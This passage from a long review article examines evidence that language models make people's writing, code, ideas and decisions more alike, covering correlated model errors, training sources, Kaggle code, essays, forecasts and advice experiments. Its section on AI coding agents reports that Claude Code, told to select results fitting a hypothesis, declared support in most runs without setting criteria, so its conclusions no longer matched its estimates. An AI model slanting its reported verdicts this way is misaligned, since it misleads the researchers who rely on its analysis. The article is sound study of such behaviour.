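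The formula for the error of a group's average shows what this means for someone who consults all three. With n advisers whose errors correlate at ρ, the average is as accurate as that of a smaller number of independent advisers of the same quality:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) = 1.18

Three models are thus equivalent to only slightly more than one independent model. Adding more models with equally correlated errors would never raise that number above 1/0.77, or about 1.3.

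Spiro concludes that the three models act as "a single oracle with noise". The arithmetic is right, but the correlation is weaker evidence of shared thinking than it looks, because every forecaster's error on a question depends on the same outcome. If an unlikely event happens, all sensible forecasters will have been too low. Suppose that half of all questions turn out yes, and that two forecasters give an average of 60% on those questions and 40% on the others. Suppose also that their answers vary around these averages independently, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The shared part of their error variance is then 0.4² = 0.16 and the private part is 0.2² = 0.04, so their errors correlate at

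0.16 / (0.16 + 0.04) = 0.8

These two forecasters share no bias or source except what informs them about the outcome, yet they look as closely linked as Spiro's models. They are also about as accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.20, compared with 0.16 to 0.18 for the models. Averaging their forecasts helps very little, but replacing one of them with an equally skilled forecaster who had never used a language model might help just as little.

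Spiro compares this with a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but takes that figure from earlier research. At a correlation of 0.2, three advisers would be equivalent to 2.1 independent ones. It is unknown whether three people would do that well on these 568 questions. A fair test would measure people's errors on the same questions.

Newer models have replaced all three of those Spiro studied, so the figure of 0.77 may not hold today. More recent measurements of related forms of similarity give mixed results. Nakayashiki and Watanabe found about three times as much agreement between two models from 2026 as between two from 2024, though a larger share of their newer models were large commercial ones. They also cite Goel and colleagues, who found that more capable models make more similar errors on multiple-choice tests. Parikh's census, which includes models as recent as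 GPT-6.1, shows no general trend once small and large models are separated. Successive GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen releases moved closer to the common answers, but several recent Claude models moved away from them.

### Where the similarity comes from

*Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* (Dolan, 2026) quotes Wenger's explanation that developers train most models on roughly the same text from the internet. That would explain why models from rival companies resemble one another. Models don't necessarily favor the most frequent word, though. "Potato" is more common in English than "carrot", yet it made up only 4 of the 828 vegetables in Parikh's census. But total frequency is a crude measure, because it counts every mention of potatoes, not just those that treat them as a typical vegetable.

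Preference training, the stage that uses people's ratings of replies, may also make models' answers more alike. Developers usually rely on a reward model, a second program that predicts those ratings. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers, and found that reward models' scores matched the ratings less closely among answers that people liked about equally. If a reward model scores one of two equally good answers higher, training will favour that answer. This could plausibly reduce variety, but Jiang and colleagues didn't test whether it caused the similarity they observed.

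Some developers publish a copy of their model after each stage of training, so researchers can see when the similarity appears. Most of it is present before preference training begins. Parikh found this in one such model, OLMo 3.1 32B. The first copy was a base model, which has learned to continue text but not yet to follow instructions, and 23% of its answers matched the most common answer among the 105 models. The share rose to 54% after training on sample instructions and answers, and to 58% after preference training.

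Part of that first jump comes from learning to answer questions at all. Parikh therefore also checked which of the common answers each base model gave the highest probability. In 56% to 68% of categories, that answer was already the one the 105 models gave most often, compared with 17% by chance.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, trained a base model on 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors, none of which concerned the topics they would ask about. One comparison was still clearly the most common in the model's answers about each of time, nostalgia, doubt and language, though not hope. Adding one example of the most common comparison greatly increased its share, to between 48% and 92% of answers. Adding one example that compared time to a sandwich had no such effect, and a river remained the most common comparison for time.

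Instruction training can introduce a preference, although Fortier and colleagues conclude that it can only reveal and amplify one. Five to seven copies of an odd metaphor were enough to teach it, even among about a thousand examples. OLMo's base model never produced "serendipity" in 199 attempts at picking a word, but after instruction training that was the most common choice, at 14%.

Later training also affects how closely a model's answers match those of other models. Two DeepSeek models built on the same base model had different favourites in 40 of Parikh's 96 categories, and the newer one gave far more unusual answers. The evidence suggests that most of the shared preferences come from the original training text, and that developers' later choices determine how much those preferences dominate a model's answers. The intermediate stages of the leading commercial models aren't public, so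 for them this is an inference from open models.

### Asking for something different

Users can try to get more variety by asking for it. Wenger and Kenett told models to be as novel and bold as possible and promised them $200 for the best score. The average distance between the models' lists of unusual uses rose from 0.459 to 0.576, which closed about two fifths of the gap with people. But an instruction to be bland and unoriginal also raised it, to 0.492, so some of the gain may come from changing the prompt at all. Users can also make the choice of words more random, but Dolan reports that this soon produced gibberish.

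Asking models for something unusual can also lead many of them to the same new answer. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, they named 12 different fruits, up from 4 when asked simply for a fruit. But 44% of the answers were durian, and the three most common fruits made up 84%.

Jiang and colleagues had argued that a robust way to restore variety would require changes in training, partly because the alternative sampling method they tried had failed to do so. Schaeffer and colleagues object that one method's failure is weak evidence about others, and that no one had shown that this method increases variety. They tried rewording the prompt in five ways, such as asking the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery. Similarity scores fell. Among the answers that could be sorted by idea, the share with the most common idea dropped from 48% to about 35% under the strongest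 rewordings.

But the number of different ideas did not increase significantly. The share of answers that couldn't be sorted also rose from 20% to around 40%, which makes the comparison less certain. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't test whether the new metaphors were good. If they are, companies could add such instructions behind the scenes, and users would get more variety without having to ask.

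## Has people's work become more alike, in wording or in ideas?

Models that give similar answers make people's work more alike only if people keep those answers. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) tested this with short stories, and much of the later research cites it.

In one experiment, 293 people each wrote an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Ninety-five worked alone. The others could ask GPT-4 for a three-sentence story idea, either once or up to five times, and 88% of them did. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to AI. Access to one idea raised novelty ratings by 5.4%, and access to up to five raised them by 8.1%. Writers who had scored low on a creativity test gained the most, and the highest scorers gained almost nothing.

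Doshi and Hauser measured variety by comparing each story's embedding with the average embedding of the other stories in its group. On a scale from 0 to 100, access to one AI-generated idea raised this similarity by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. Scores for stories by people working alone spanned 8.1 points, so the increases equal 10.7% and 8.9% of that range. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer does better with the AI's help while readers get a narrower range of stories.

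De Rooij and Biskjaer have since pooled 61 results from 19 studies that compared people using generative AI with people working without it (*Does generative AI make us think alike?*, 2026). Their conference paper, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an average effect of d = 0.334, so AI use raised similarity by about a third of a standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random similarity score from the AI group would be higher than one from the non-AI group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference. The effect is statistically significant, and publication bias doesn't explain it. But some studies measured similarity with embeddings and others with human ratings, so the average is only a rough guide to the size of the effect.

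The effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, and weaker in open exercises, such as listing uses for a paperclip. Most decisions are more like the transport problem, so the average may understate the effect on them.

In a few of the studies, people also did a new task after they had stopped using AI, and their work still tended to be more alike. If this holds up, people are doing more than pasting in a model's suggestions. Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, notes that this finding is tentative and rests on a small group of studies. The same is true of the small effect that de Rooij and Biskjaer found in essays and artworks from outside the laboratory.

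### More uniform prose

The largest study of wording, *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026), covers over 880,000 texts. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues scored how complex the language was in Reddit stories, local news articles and computer-science abstracts, and measured how much the scores varied each month. In all three, the variance fell faster after ChatGPT's release than before it.

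This is only suggestive evidence that ChatGPT was the cause. The abstracts had been growing more uniform for years before its release. In the news articles, variance dropped abruptly when ChatGPT was released, probably too early for newsrooms' use of it to be the reason. The share of the articles' text that a detector attributed to AI also didn't significantly predict later changes.

Sourati and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment. They took 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT and had three models, all now several generations old, rephrase them or correct their grammar. They report that variance fell by 21% to 50%. The fall was statistically significant in ten of the twelve main comparisons. In one of the other two, where Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts, variance rose by 23%.

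The rewriting also changed how the authors came across. Sourati and colleagues trained programs to predict authors' traits from their original texts, then applied them to the rewritten versions. The predictions became less accurate, and the programs more often classified authors as older and as Democrats, including authors who were Republicans. So the models' edits made the writing more alike and also shifted its style in particular directions.

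People can edit a model's draft to sound more like themselves, but this only partly restores the variety. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), each participant's edited drafts still resembled other participants' edited drafts more than they resembled their own unaided writing.

Sourati and colleagues conclude that the models changed the style of the texts but kept their core content, because 87% of the rewritten texts had an embedding similarity above 0.95 to the original. This is weak evidence that the arguments stayed the same, since an edit that reverses one clause could easily score that high. The score also compares each text only with its own original, so it would not reveal whether many texts had shifted slightly in meaning in the same direction.

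### Seed 42

Wording and ideas are easier to separate in software, where two programmers can implement the same method with completely different variable and function names. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, used this separation to study Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. The study covers 61,565 programs that contestants published in 285 contests between 2019 and mid-2026.

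Many programs use random numbers, for example to divide data into two parts. A programmer can set a seed, a starting value that makes the computer produce the same "random" numbers every time, so that other people can reproduce the result. Programmers generally consider the choice of seed unimportant, and many have long chosen 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

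When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, about 42% of the programs that set a random seed used 42 at least once. By May 2026, 91.9% did. The share rose by 0.3 percentage points a month before the release and by about 1.2 points a month afterwards. At the earlier pace, it would have reached only about 56% by May 2026. (Burtch's text gives the later rate as 0.92, but in the regression 0.92 is the amount added to the earlier rate.) Programs with more AI-like comments were also more likely to use 42, even among programs by the same contestant.

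This homogenisation is almost as complete as it could be, but it shows almost nothing about how people solve problems. To find out whether their methods had converged too, Burtch needed separate measures of wording and approach. The wording measure counts the names and symbols in each program, singly and in adjacent pairs, and gives more weight to those that few programs contain. The approach measure uses an embedding model built to match programs by what they do. Burtch tried both measures on 25 test programs that combined five methods with five ways of naming variables.

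| Pair of test programs | Distance in wording | Distance in approach |
|---|---|---|
| Same method, different names | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| Different methods, same names | 0.10 | 0.27 |

Burtch then compared the real programs within each contest, after removing comments and hiding the seeds so that the spread of 42 couldn't affect the results. After ChatGPT's release, the programs grew more alike in wording, such as variable names and the functions used to load and plot data. Burtch found no significant narrowing of approach, including in the choice of machine-learning algorithms. The results were similar for contestants who had taken part before the release, so an influx of beginners doesn't explain them.

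The strength of this evidence against a narrowing of approach depends on the measure. Compared with the earlier trend, the average distance in wording fell by 0.0017 a month. The average distance in approach fell by an estimated 0.0007 a month, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.0021 to a rise of 0.0006, so by this measure approaches could have been converging as fast as wording. The other measure is effective rank, roughly the number of independent ways in which a contest's programs differ. For wording, it started at about 33 and fell by 0.16 a month relative to the earlier trend, or almost seven by May 2026. For approach, it started at about 25, and the confidence interval excludes a fall of more than 0.02 a month, which would total less than one over the same period.

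There is also some evidence of a small narrowing. Burtch trained a classifier to recognise AI-written comments and used it to estimate how common AI use was in each contest. Where the share of programs with AI-written comments was ten percentage points higher, the average distance was 0.017 lower for wording and 0.009 lower for approach. Both differences are statistically significant. The evidence suggests that wording clearly converged, while approaches converged much less or not at all.

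Even a small narrowing could matter if it makes people fail together. Kaggle contestants can see their scores on one set of test data, but the final result depends on hidden data. In contests where the programs were more alike, scores tended to drop further on the hidden data, and severe drops were about twice as common in the most uniform contests. Burtch can't tell whether similarity caused this, because the contests set different problems, and some problems may lead to both similar programs and larger drops.

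### What people leave to the model

Burtch attributes the pattern to the choices people delegate to AI. A contestant may tell an AI assistant which algorithm to use but say nothing about the seed or how to load the data. The assistant fills these gaps with its defaults. Since models tend to have similar defaults, programs become more alike in those places, but they stay varied where people make the choices themselves. Doshi and Hauser's result fits this explanation, because their writers asked the model for story ideas and the stories became more alike.

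The hypothesis is plausible, but Burtch had no record of what contestants asked their assistants. Competition could also explain the result. To win, Kaggle contestants have a reason to look for an approach that others have missed, and a public ranking quickly shows them whether it works. Burtch expects more convergence in routine programming, where someone may want a bug fixed without caring how it is done. People may also let the model choose the approach if they believe it will choose better than they would.

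Burtch also cites a trial with students in support. Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues (2026), in *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?*, gave 1,053 first-year students 45 minutes to recommend how a university's merchandise shop could attract more alumni. Some students had access to ChatGPT. Access raised their marks by 0.86 points on a five-point scale, from 2.09 in the control group, and the variety of ideas across students stayed about the same. Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI.

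Burtch takes this to mean that ChatGPT polished the students' prose but did not change their ideas. However, about half of the gain in marks remained after Asirvatham and colleagues accounted for the number of ideas, their coherence and other features of the text. The recommendations also moved closer to those of three experts. ChatGPT therefore seems to have shifted the students' recommendations in a common direction without making them noticeably more alike.

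A short training in causal reasoning made the students' ideas more varied, even when they also had ChatGPT. The training didn't improve their marks, because the raters preferred conventional solutions. Students who care about marks would therefore have little reason to keep their ideas distinctive, though a Kaggle contestant might win with a distinctive idea.

### When the argument changes

The evidence from essays is less reassuring. Abdulhai and colleagues had people write essays on money and happiness, 55 with access to a model and 45 without AI. Of the 55, 28 were light users, who generated less than 40% of their text with the model, and the other 27 relied on it heavily. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people without access. Heavy users' essays also formed a tight cluster in an embedding map, away from those written without AI, while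 light users' essays resembled those written without AI. Heavy users felt that their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were as satisfied with them as the other participants were with theirs.

Abdulhai and colleagues assigned access at random, but participants chose how heavily to use the model. People with no strong view about money and happiness may have been more willing to let it write for them, and some of them would have written a neutral essay anyway. The trial therefore can't show how much of the difference the model caused.

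Another part of their study avoids this problem. Eighty-six students had written essays about self-driving cars in 2021, received expert comments and revised their drafts. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to three newer models. The students' own revisions had changed the meaning of their essays slightly and in various directions. The models' revisions changed it more, mostly towards support for self-driving cars. Instructions to correct only the grammar did not reliably prevent this. The students had no chance to reject the models' edits, though, so the result doesn't show what people would accept.

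If an AI detector is right, many peer reviewers for a major machine-learning conference in 2026 let a model judge papers for them. The detector attributed 21% of the reviews to AI. Reviewers had good reason to be careful, because the conference had banned AI-written reviews and senior scientists could see who had submitted each one. Abdulhai and colleagues selected about 9,000 papers that had one review by a person and one by a model. The AI reviews gave scores a point higher on average. They put less weight on a paper's clarity and significance and more on whether others could reproduce or scale up the work.

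### Can both be true?

Much of this evidence is compatible if how alike people's work becomes depends less on how much they use a model than on which choices they leave to it. Kaggle contestants mostly seem to have left it names, random seeds and routine code. In the essay trial, heavy users may have let it choose the argument, while light users chose their own.

The grammar edits don't fit this explanation, because the writer had specified everything, down to the wording, and the models still changed the argument. Specifying a choice protects it only if the model follows the instruction or the user notices when it doesn't. A Kaggle contestant whose assistant swaps one algorithm for another may see the score change, but an essay writer has to reread the text closely to notice a changed argument.

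College applications are another difficult case, because applicants have good reason to stand out and a personal statement is supposed to be about their own lives. In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues compared the statements of 372,793 applicants from before and after ChatGPT's release. The words became more varied but the ideas became more alike, the reverse of what Burtch found in code. Applicants and essay questions may also have changed over those years, but Moon and colleagues found the same pattern in three controlled experiments. Burtch's hypothesis can explain this only if many applicants let a model choose or reshape their themes.

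*The Digital Divide in Generative AI* (2026), a study of 81,663 applications to one selective university, found that surface features of the language became more alike after 2023. The two findings about wording may not conflict, because essays can each use a wider vocabulary and still become more like one another.

The instructions people give a model also affect which features converge. Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, had a model rewrite 1,375 student essays under three different instructions and had another model score the results. Variation in how the essays held together fell by 70% to 78%, while the number of perspectives in them varied more. Variation in the depth of argument fell or rose depending on how specific the instruction was. Within each condition, the model followed the same instruction for every essay, so any added variety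 did not come from students asking for different things.

To test Burtch's hypothesis directly, researchers could record people's positions and reasons before they use a model, then randomly assign some of them to state these in their requests and others to leave them out. Judges who didn't know the assignments would classify the arguments in the finished texts. If Burtch is right, the arguments should converge only among people who left out their positions and reasons. If they converge in both groups, models are changing the arguments people specify, and people are accepting the changes.

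## Do people who consult models reason and decide more alike?

People can share a model's wording, or even its story ideas, and still make decisions in their own ways. In a 2026 opinion article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Sourati and colleagues argue that this independence is also at risk. Their argument covers language, perspective (people's beliefs, values and ways of framing an issue) and reasoning (how people solve problems and come up with ideas).

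### What the argument rests on

Models learn the most common patterns in their training text, which overrepresents rich, English-speaking societies. Developers then reward models for correct and helpful answers, but rarely for reaching them in varied ways. As more people consult the same few models, they pick up the models' framings and habits of reasoning. What these people write later becomes training text for new models, which further narrows the range of framings and reasoning. Some of the evidence for these steps comes from studies of people and some from studies of models.

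| Step | Main evidence that Sourati and colleagues cite | Data about |
|---|---|---|
| People naturally reason in different ways | Menominee (Native American) children often group animals by shared habitat, European-American children by biological category | People |
| Models express a narrow range of views | In 1,000 runs of surveys on values, GPT-3.5's answers varied much less than people's and were closer to Western ones | Models |
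| Models reason in a narrow range of ways | On tasks where people's varied guesses average out near the truth, models all gave much the same "ideal" answer | Models |
| People accept what a model offers | Writers often chose a suggested continuation that seemed good enough instead of composing their own | People |
| People take on a model's views | Writing with a model that favoured or opposed social media shifted people's own opinions of it | People |
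| People's ideas become more alike | People who used ChatGPT had more ideas, but different people's ideas were more similar | People |
| People adopt a model's way of reasoning and keep it | None | – |

The last row is the claim that people will come to think alike, and Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that long-term studies of people's reasoning are lacking. Participants in the social media experiment did change their minds, but they moved toward the view of the model they wrote with. Some used a model that favoured social media and others used one that opposed it, so the two groups' opinions probably moved apart.

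Sourati and colleagues also argue that models, unlike schools and books, do the reasoning for the user. This is a good reason to worry about dependence, but it also casts doubt on whether users will come to reason like the model, because people who never work through its reasoning may not learn it.

Newer research on decisions also studies models' own choices rather than those of people who consult them. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 500 people and 26 models for numbers that the law leaves to judgment, such as how many minutes a typical traffic stop should take. The models' answers mostly fell within the range of people's answers but varied less. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), models traded in simulated markets where human trading produces bubbles and crashes. The models kept prices close to the asset's underlying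 value and ended up with more similar portfolios than people do. Both results would matter if models replaced jurors or traders, but they don't show what happens when a juror or trader asks a model for advice.

### Forecasts with and without a model

A direct test would randomly give some people access to a model, then compare the spread of decisions among people with and without access. Few experiments do this. The closest is a forecasting experiment, *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024), which had 991 people predict six numbers in November 2023, including how many commercial flights would be operating worldwide on December 31. Two groups could consult GPT-4 Turbo. One group's assistant had instructions to follow the practices of expert forecasters, and the other's had instructions to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar things had happened before.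 A control group had an older, weaker model with instructions not to forecast.

Average error was 24% lower with the expert-style assistant and 28% lower with the overconfident one than in the control group. The researchers had expected the crowd's combined forecast to get worse because everyone in a group was consulting the same assistant. The data didn't consistently support this.

Their published figures also show that variety fell on most questions. The standard deviation of a group's forecasts is always at least the standard deviation of its absolute errors (the sizes of its errors, ignoring direction). It is also never more than

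√(average absolute error² + standard deviation of absolute errors²)

Schoenegger and colleagues measured errors on each question in units of the control group's standard deviation, so the control group's forecasts had a spread of at least 1. On the flights question, people with the overconfident assistant had an average error of 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.10, so their forecasts had a spread of at most 0.104, or about a tenth of the control group's at most. The same calculation shows that the assisted group had a smaller spread than the control group in eight of the twelve comparisons. It doesn't settle which group had the smaller spread in the other four.

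People's decisions became more alike, but much of the lost variety was probably worthless. Before the researchers trimmed extreme values, average errors on some questions differed up to a thousandfold between groups, which suggests that some people were guessing wildly. An assistant would remove such guesses just by conveying the right order of magnitude. That might also explain why the overconfident assistant helped, even though its own forecasts, when the researchers asked for them directly, were too high on all six questions, by 13% to 471%. People who simply copied those forecasts would often have done badly.

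### Following advice away from the crowd

Experiments on moral dilemmas usually measure whether people's judgments shift towards a model's advice. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), people judged whether it was right to sacrifice one life to save five. ChatGPT's advice influenced their judgments whether or not it came with an argument.

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, gave 165 people in Russia 18 similar dilemmas. Some participants first heard an "AI" adviser, which was actually a researcher playing recorded messages in a robotic voice. Others joined a video call in which six actors all gave the same scripted answers. Adding a sentence or two of philosophical reasons increased the adviser's influence to nearly that of the actors. The two experiments therefore gave conflicting results on whether reasons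 make a difference.

Neither shows that people became more alike. In 12 of the 18 dilemmas, Venerina and colleagues deliberately had the adviser give answers that most people would reject. Suppose 90% of people would choose option A without advice. Two random people would then disagree 18% of the time. If everyone is advised to choose B and the share choosing A falls to 70%, two random people would disagree 42% of the time. Shared advice makes people's choices more varied when it draws some of them away from a common answer, at least until about half have switched.

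Advice doesn't always change people's decisions, either. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment with 572 participants, including the human advisers. Researchers entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. Neither kind of advice changed how much people chose to give. This is evidence that advice didn't raise or lower donations overall, but it could still have made the amounts people gave more alike.

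*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) studied small groups whose members each knew different things about several candidates and had to agree on one. A model that addressed the whole group brought out the most information about the best candidate. A model that helped members individually brought out less, but these groups nearly always chose correctly once at least one member had enough information to identify the best candidate. So a group that shares more information does not necessarily use it better.

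### Letting an agent choose

People can also let a model make the choice. In *The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025), 348 people picked 10 to 15 films from a list of 150, then did the same for books and podcasts. Agents running on GPT-5-mini picked the same number of items for each person. A generic agent had no information about the person, while a personalised agent had a 20-line summary of their ChatGPT history. The table shows how the agents' choices differed from people's own, in standard deviations.

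| | Generic agent | Personalised agent |
|---|---|---|
| How unusual the choices were | −2.20 | +0.74 |
| Variety of topics within one person's choices | +0.29 | No significant difference |
| Variety of content within one person's choices | +0.29 | −0.18 |

The generic agent chose much more popular items than people did. This is partly a result of the design, because an agent with no information about its users has no basis for choosing different films for different people. The personalised agent chose less popular items than people did, but its selection for each person covered a narrower range of content. Matz and colleagues conclude that personalisation preserves differences between people but reduces variety within each person's choices.

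But the personalised agent did not reliably make choices more distinctive. In an earlier study, Matz and colleagues had GPT-4o choose, for each of 1,000 Facebook users, between pairs of pages the user already followed. Both agents tended to choose the more popular page, and the tendency was stronger for the generic agent (0.21 standard deviations, compared with 0.08). The baseline was a random pick from each pair, so the study compared the agents with people's existing tastes rather than with new decisions.

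Matz told CBS News (*AI could make people dull, one scientist fears. Here's why*) that language models predict the most likely next word, and "by definition, that's average". This fits the generic agent better than the personalised one, which chose less popular items than its users did. Those choices didn't necessarily reflect what was distinctive about the users, because people with unusual tastes were generally no more likely than others to get unusual choices from their agents. The main exception was agents that could see what the person had already chosen from the same list.

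The experiment also tested something closer to ordinary advice, in which people chose for themselves from lists of films, books and podcasts. The lists were in random order, in an order ChatGPT had chosen for everyone, or in an order it had personalised. The three groups' choices were almost equally unusual and varied. People who made the final decision themselves showed little sign of homogenisation, whereas handing the decision to a generic agent had a large effect. However, reordering a list is a weak form of advice, and a chatbot that argued for particular films might have had more influence.

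### Traces in public forecasts

Outside the laboratory, researchers rarely know who has consulted a model, so Spiro, who also measured correlated errors between models, looked for indirect signs of influence on the forecasting site Metaculus. The second of three studies used 179 yes-or-no questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch on November 30, 2022. For each, Spiro compared the last community forecast before November 2022 with the first after February 1, 2023. The community forecast is a median that gives more weight to recent predictions.

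The forecasts did tend to move towards the answers that three language models later gave (r = 0.20, p = 0.007). But models' answers contain information about what actually happened, and people also learn more as time passes. Both could move towards the truth without influencing each other. Spiro therefore used a regression to separate the two:

change in forecast = β₀ + β₁ × (outcome − old forecast) + β₂ × (models' answer − old forecast)

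Here β₁ measures movement towards the truth and β₂ measures any additional movement towards the models' answer. The estimate of β₂ was 0.023 (95% confidence interval −0.027 to 0.073, p = 0.36). If the models' answer was 40 percentage points above the old forecast, the community moved an estimated 0.9 points further towards it than movement towards the truth would predict. The confidence interval for this extra movement runs from 1.1 points away from the models' answer to 2.9 points towards it.

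This result can't rule out a small influence. Spiro calculates that a study of this size would detect an effect as large as the estimate only about 23% of the time, and that a good test would need around 500 questions. The timing is a bigger problem, because the second set of forecasts begins only two months after ChatGPT's launch, but Spiro measured the pull of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which came out later. Forecasters who used ChatGPT in early 2023 may have received quite different answers.

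Spiro also found no significant change in the variance of the community forecasts (p = 0.94). This provides little evidence about homogenisation, because each question has only one community forecast at a time, so the test measures how much forecasts varied from question to question. Forecasters could have begun to agree much more on every question without changing that variance. Testing for homogenisation would require individual forecasts.

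The third study tested whether people had begun to make the same kinds of mistake as models. Spiro calculated how much the models and the community each overestimated the chance of "yes" in five subject areas. Before ChatGPT, the two patterns were similar (r = 0.87), and both overestimated most on technology. Afterwards, the similarity disappeared (r = −0.28). Spiro suggests that models learned existing human biases from their training text, and that they may reinforce those biases by appearing to confirm them independently.

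Five subject areas are too few to support this conclusion. Only six of the later questions were about health and eight about technology, and the change in correlation could easily be due to chance (p = 0.92). Shared outcomes could also explain the earlier similarity, as they could much of the correlation between models' errors. About three quarters of the questions behind the models' figures came from the earlier period, so this problem affects the earlier correlation most.

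Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to defer to these models. The community's mean squared error on the 568 questions in Spiro's first study was 0.084, about half that of the most accurate model. This gap has since narrowed. According to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the research, the combined forecasts of several models can approach the accuracy of human crowds, even when each model alone is less accurate. As models improve, forecasters have more reason to follow them, so Spiro's result may not hold today.

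### Handing over a whole analysis

When researchers hand a whole analysis to an agent, it makes dozens of decisions that they might otherwise make differently. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this makes analyses less varied. Two agents, Claude Code and Codex, each analysed from scratch 20 times whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Earlier, 73 teams of human researchers had investigated the same question with the same data.

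The agents' estimates were mostly similar to people's, and most showed no clear effect of immigration. Claude Code tried an average of 53 statistical models per run, compared with 18 for Codex and 16 per team in a random sample of 20 human teams. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex's methods were as diverse as the human teams' and that Claude Code's were more diverse.

Counting statistical models doesn't show how different they are, though. Alizadeh and colleagues also compared them on 174 possible choices, such as which countries to include. For each pair of models, they calculated what share of the choices made in either model appeared in both. The median was about 0.45 for pairs from human teams and from Claude Code, but 0.70 for pairs from Codex, so by this measure Codex's methods were much more alike than people's. Both agents also used a narrower range of country samples than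 the human teams. The experiment therefore doesn't support a general claim that agents preserve variety, but it does show that they need not all settle on one method.

The agents' conclusions were easier to influence than their estimates. With neutral instructions, Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in 2 of 20 runs, and Codex in 3. When the agents were told that the researcher believed the hypothesis, the counts were 5 and 4, but these increases could be due to chance. When they were told to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, Claude Code concluded that the data supported it in 18 runs, but Codex in only 5.

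Under the new instructions, the share of Claude Code's estimates that pointed clearly in the hypothesized direction rose only from 19% to 26%. The main change was in how it reached a verdict. Twelve of its 20 plans set no rule for what would count as support, up from 9, and at least 10 of those 12 runs declared support. Someone who read only the conclusions would think the evidence had changed.

The instructions changed which verdict most runs reached, but didn't make the verdicts more uniform. Claude Code's runs split 2 to 18 under one set of instructions and 18 to 2 under the other, so two runs picked at random would disagree about the verdict 19% of the time under either set. If researchers on both sides of a dispute gave such instructions, each side would probably get the verdict it wanted, and their conclusions would move further apart. No human researchers reviewed the agents' work,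 so the experiment can't show how many would notice that a verdict didn't follow from the estimates.

### A panel of advisers

People who don't want to rely on one model can ask several, but then they have to decide how to interpret the models' agreement. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) ran experiments in which 348 people each judged 50 cases. Depending on their group, they had to say whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. They answered before and after seeing advice from one, three or five AI advisers, each right 70% of the time.

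People were more accurate with three advisers than with one on two of the three tasks. Average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% on the income task, and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% on the dating task. The difference on the reoffending task was not significant. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

People responded strongly to whether the advisers agreed. The figures below are for the income task with three advisers, in cases where a person's first answer differed from the majority's.

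| | Advisers unanimous | Advisers split two to one |
|---|---|---|
| Person wrong, majority right: person switched to the right answer | 90% | 46% |
| Person right, majority wrong: person kept the right answer | 21% | 60% |

Unanimous advisers corrected more mistakes but also led more people to abandon correct answers. One dissenting adviser made it much easier for people to keep their own view. The other two tasks showed the same pattern. With five advisers, people's accuracy improved after advice when the panel split four to one, but not when it split three to two.

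This may have less to do with social pressure than with most participants treating agreement as evidence. They reported little pressure, with average ratings between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6, although a few wrote that they felt they had to go along with the majority. Treating agreement as evidence is reasonable if the advisers' errors are largely independent, and Tsuchiya and Baba had deliberately chosen advisers that often differed. The advisers were simple prediction programs, and GPT-4o wrote their explanations. If people respond just as strongly to agreement between commercial chatbots, whose errors are correlated, a panel of chatbots could make them more confident in a shared mistake.

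A similar problem occurs in panels made up only of models. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* reviews research in which discussion improved forecasts when a group contained different models, but not when it contained copies of the same one. Giving each model different evidence also helped to prevent herding and led to more substantial revisions than shared evidence did. Someone who consults several chatbots might therefore gain more by giving each one different material than by adding another chatbot.

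## When does relying on a model become relying too much?

Following a model when it is wrong doesn't by itself show that someone relied on it too much. In Tsuchiya and Baba's income task, most people who started with the right answer gave it up when three advisers unanimously gave the wrong one. This was perhaps a reasonable mistake. Each adviser was right 70% of the time, so if their errors had been independent, a unanimous panel would have been right about 93% of the time.

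### Measuring reliance

Rearranging the earlier rule for taking advice gives a formula for the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

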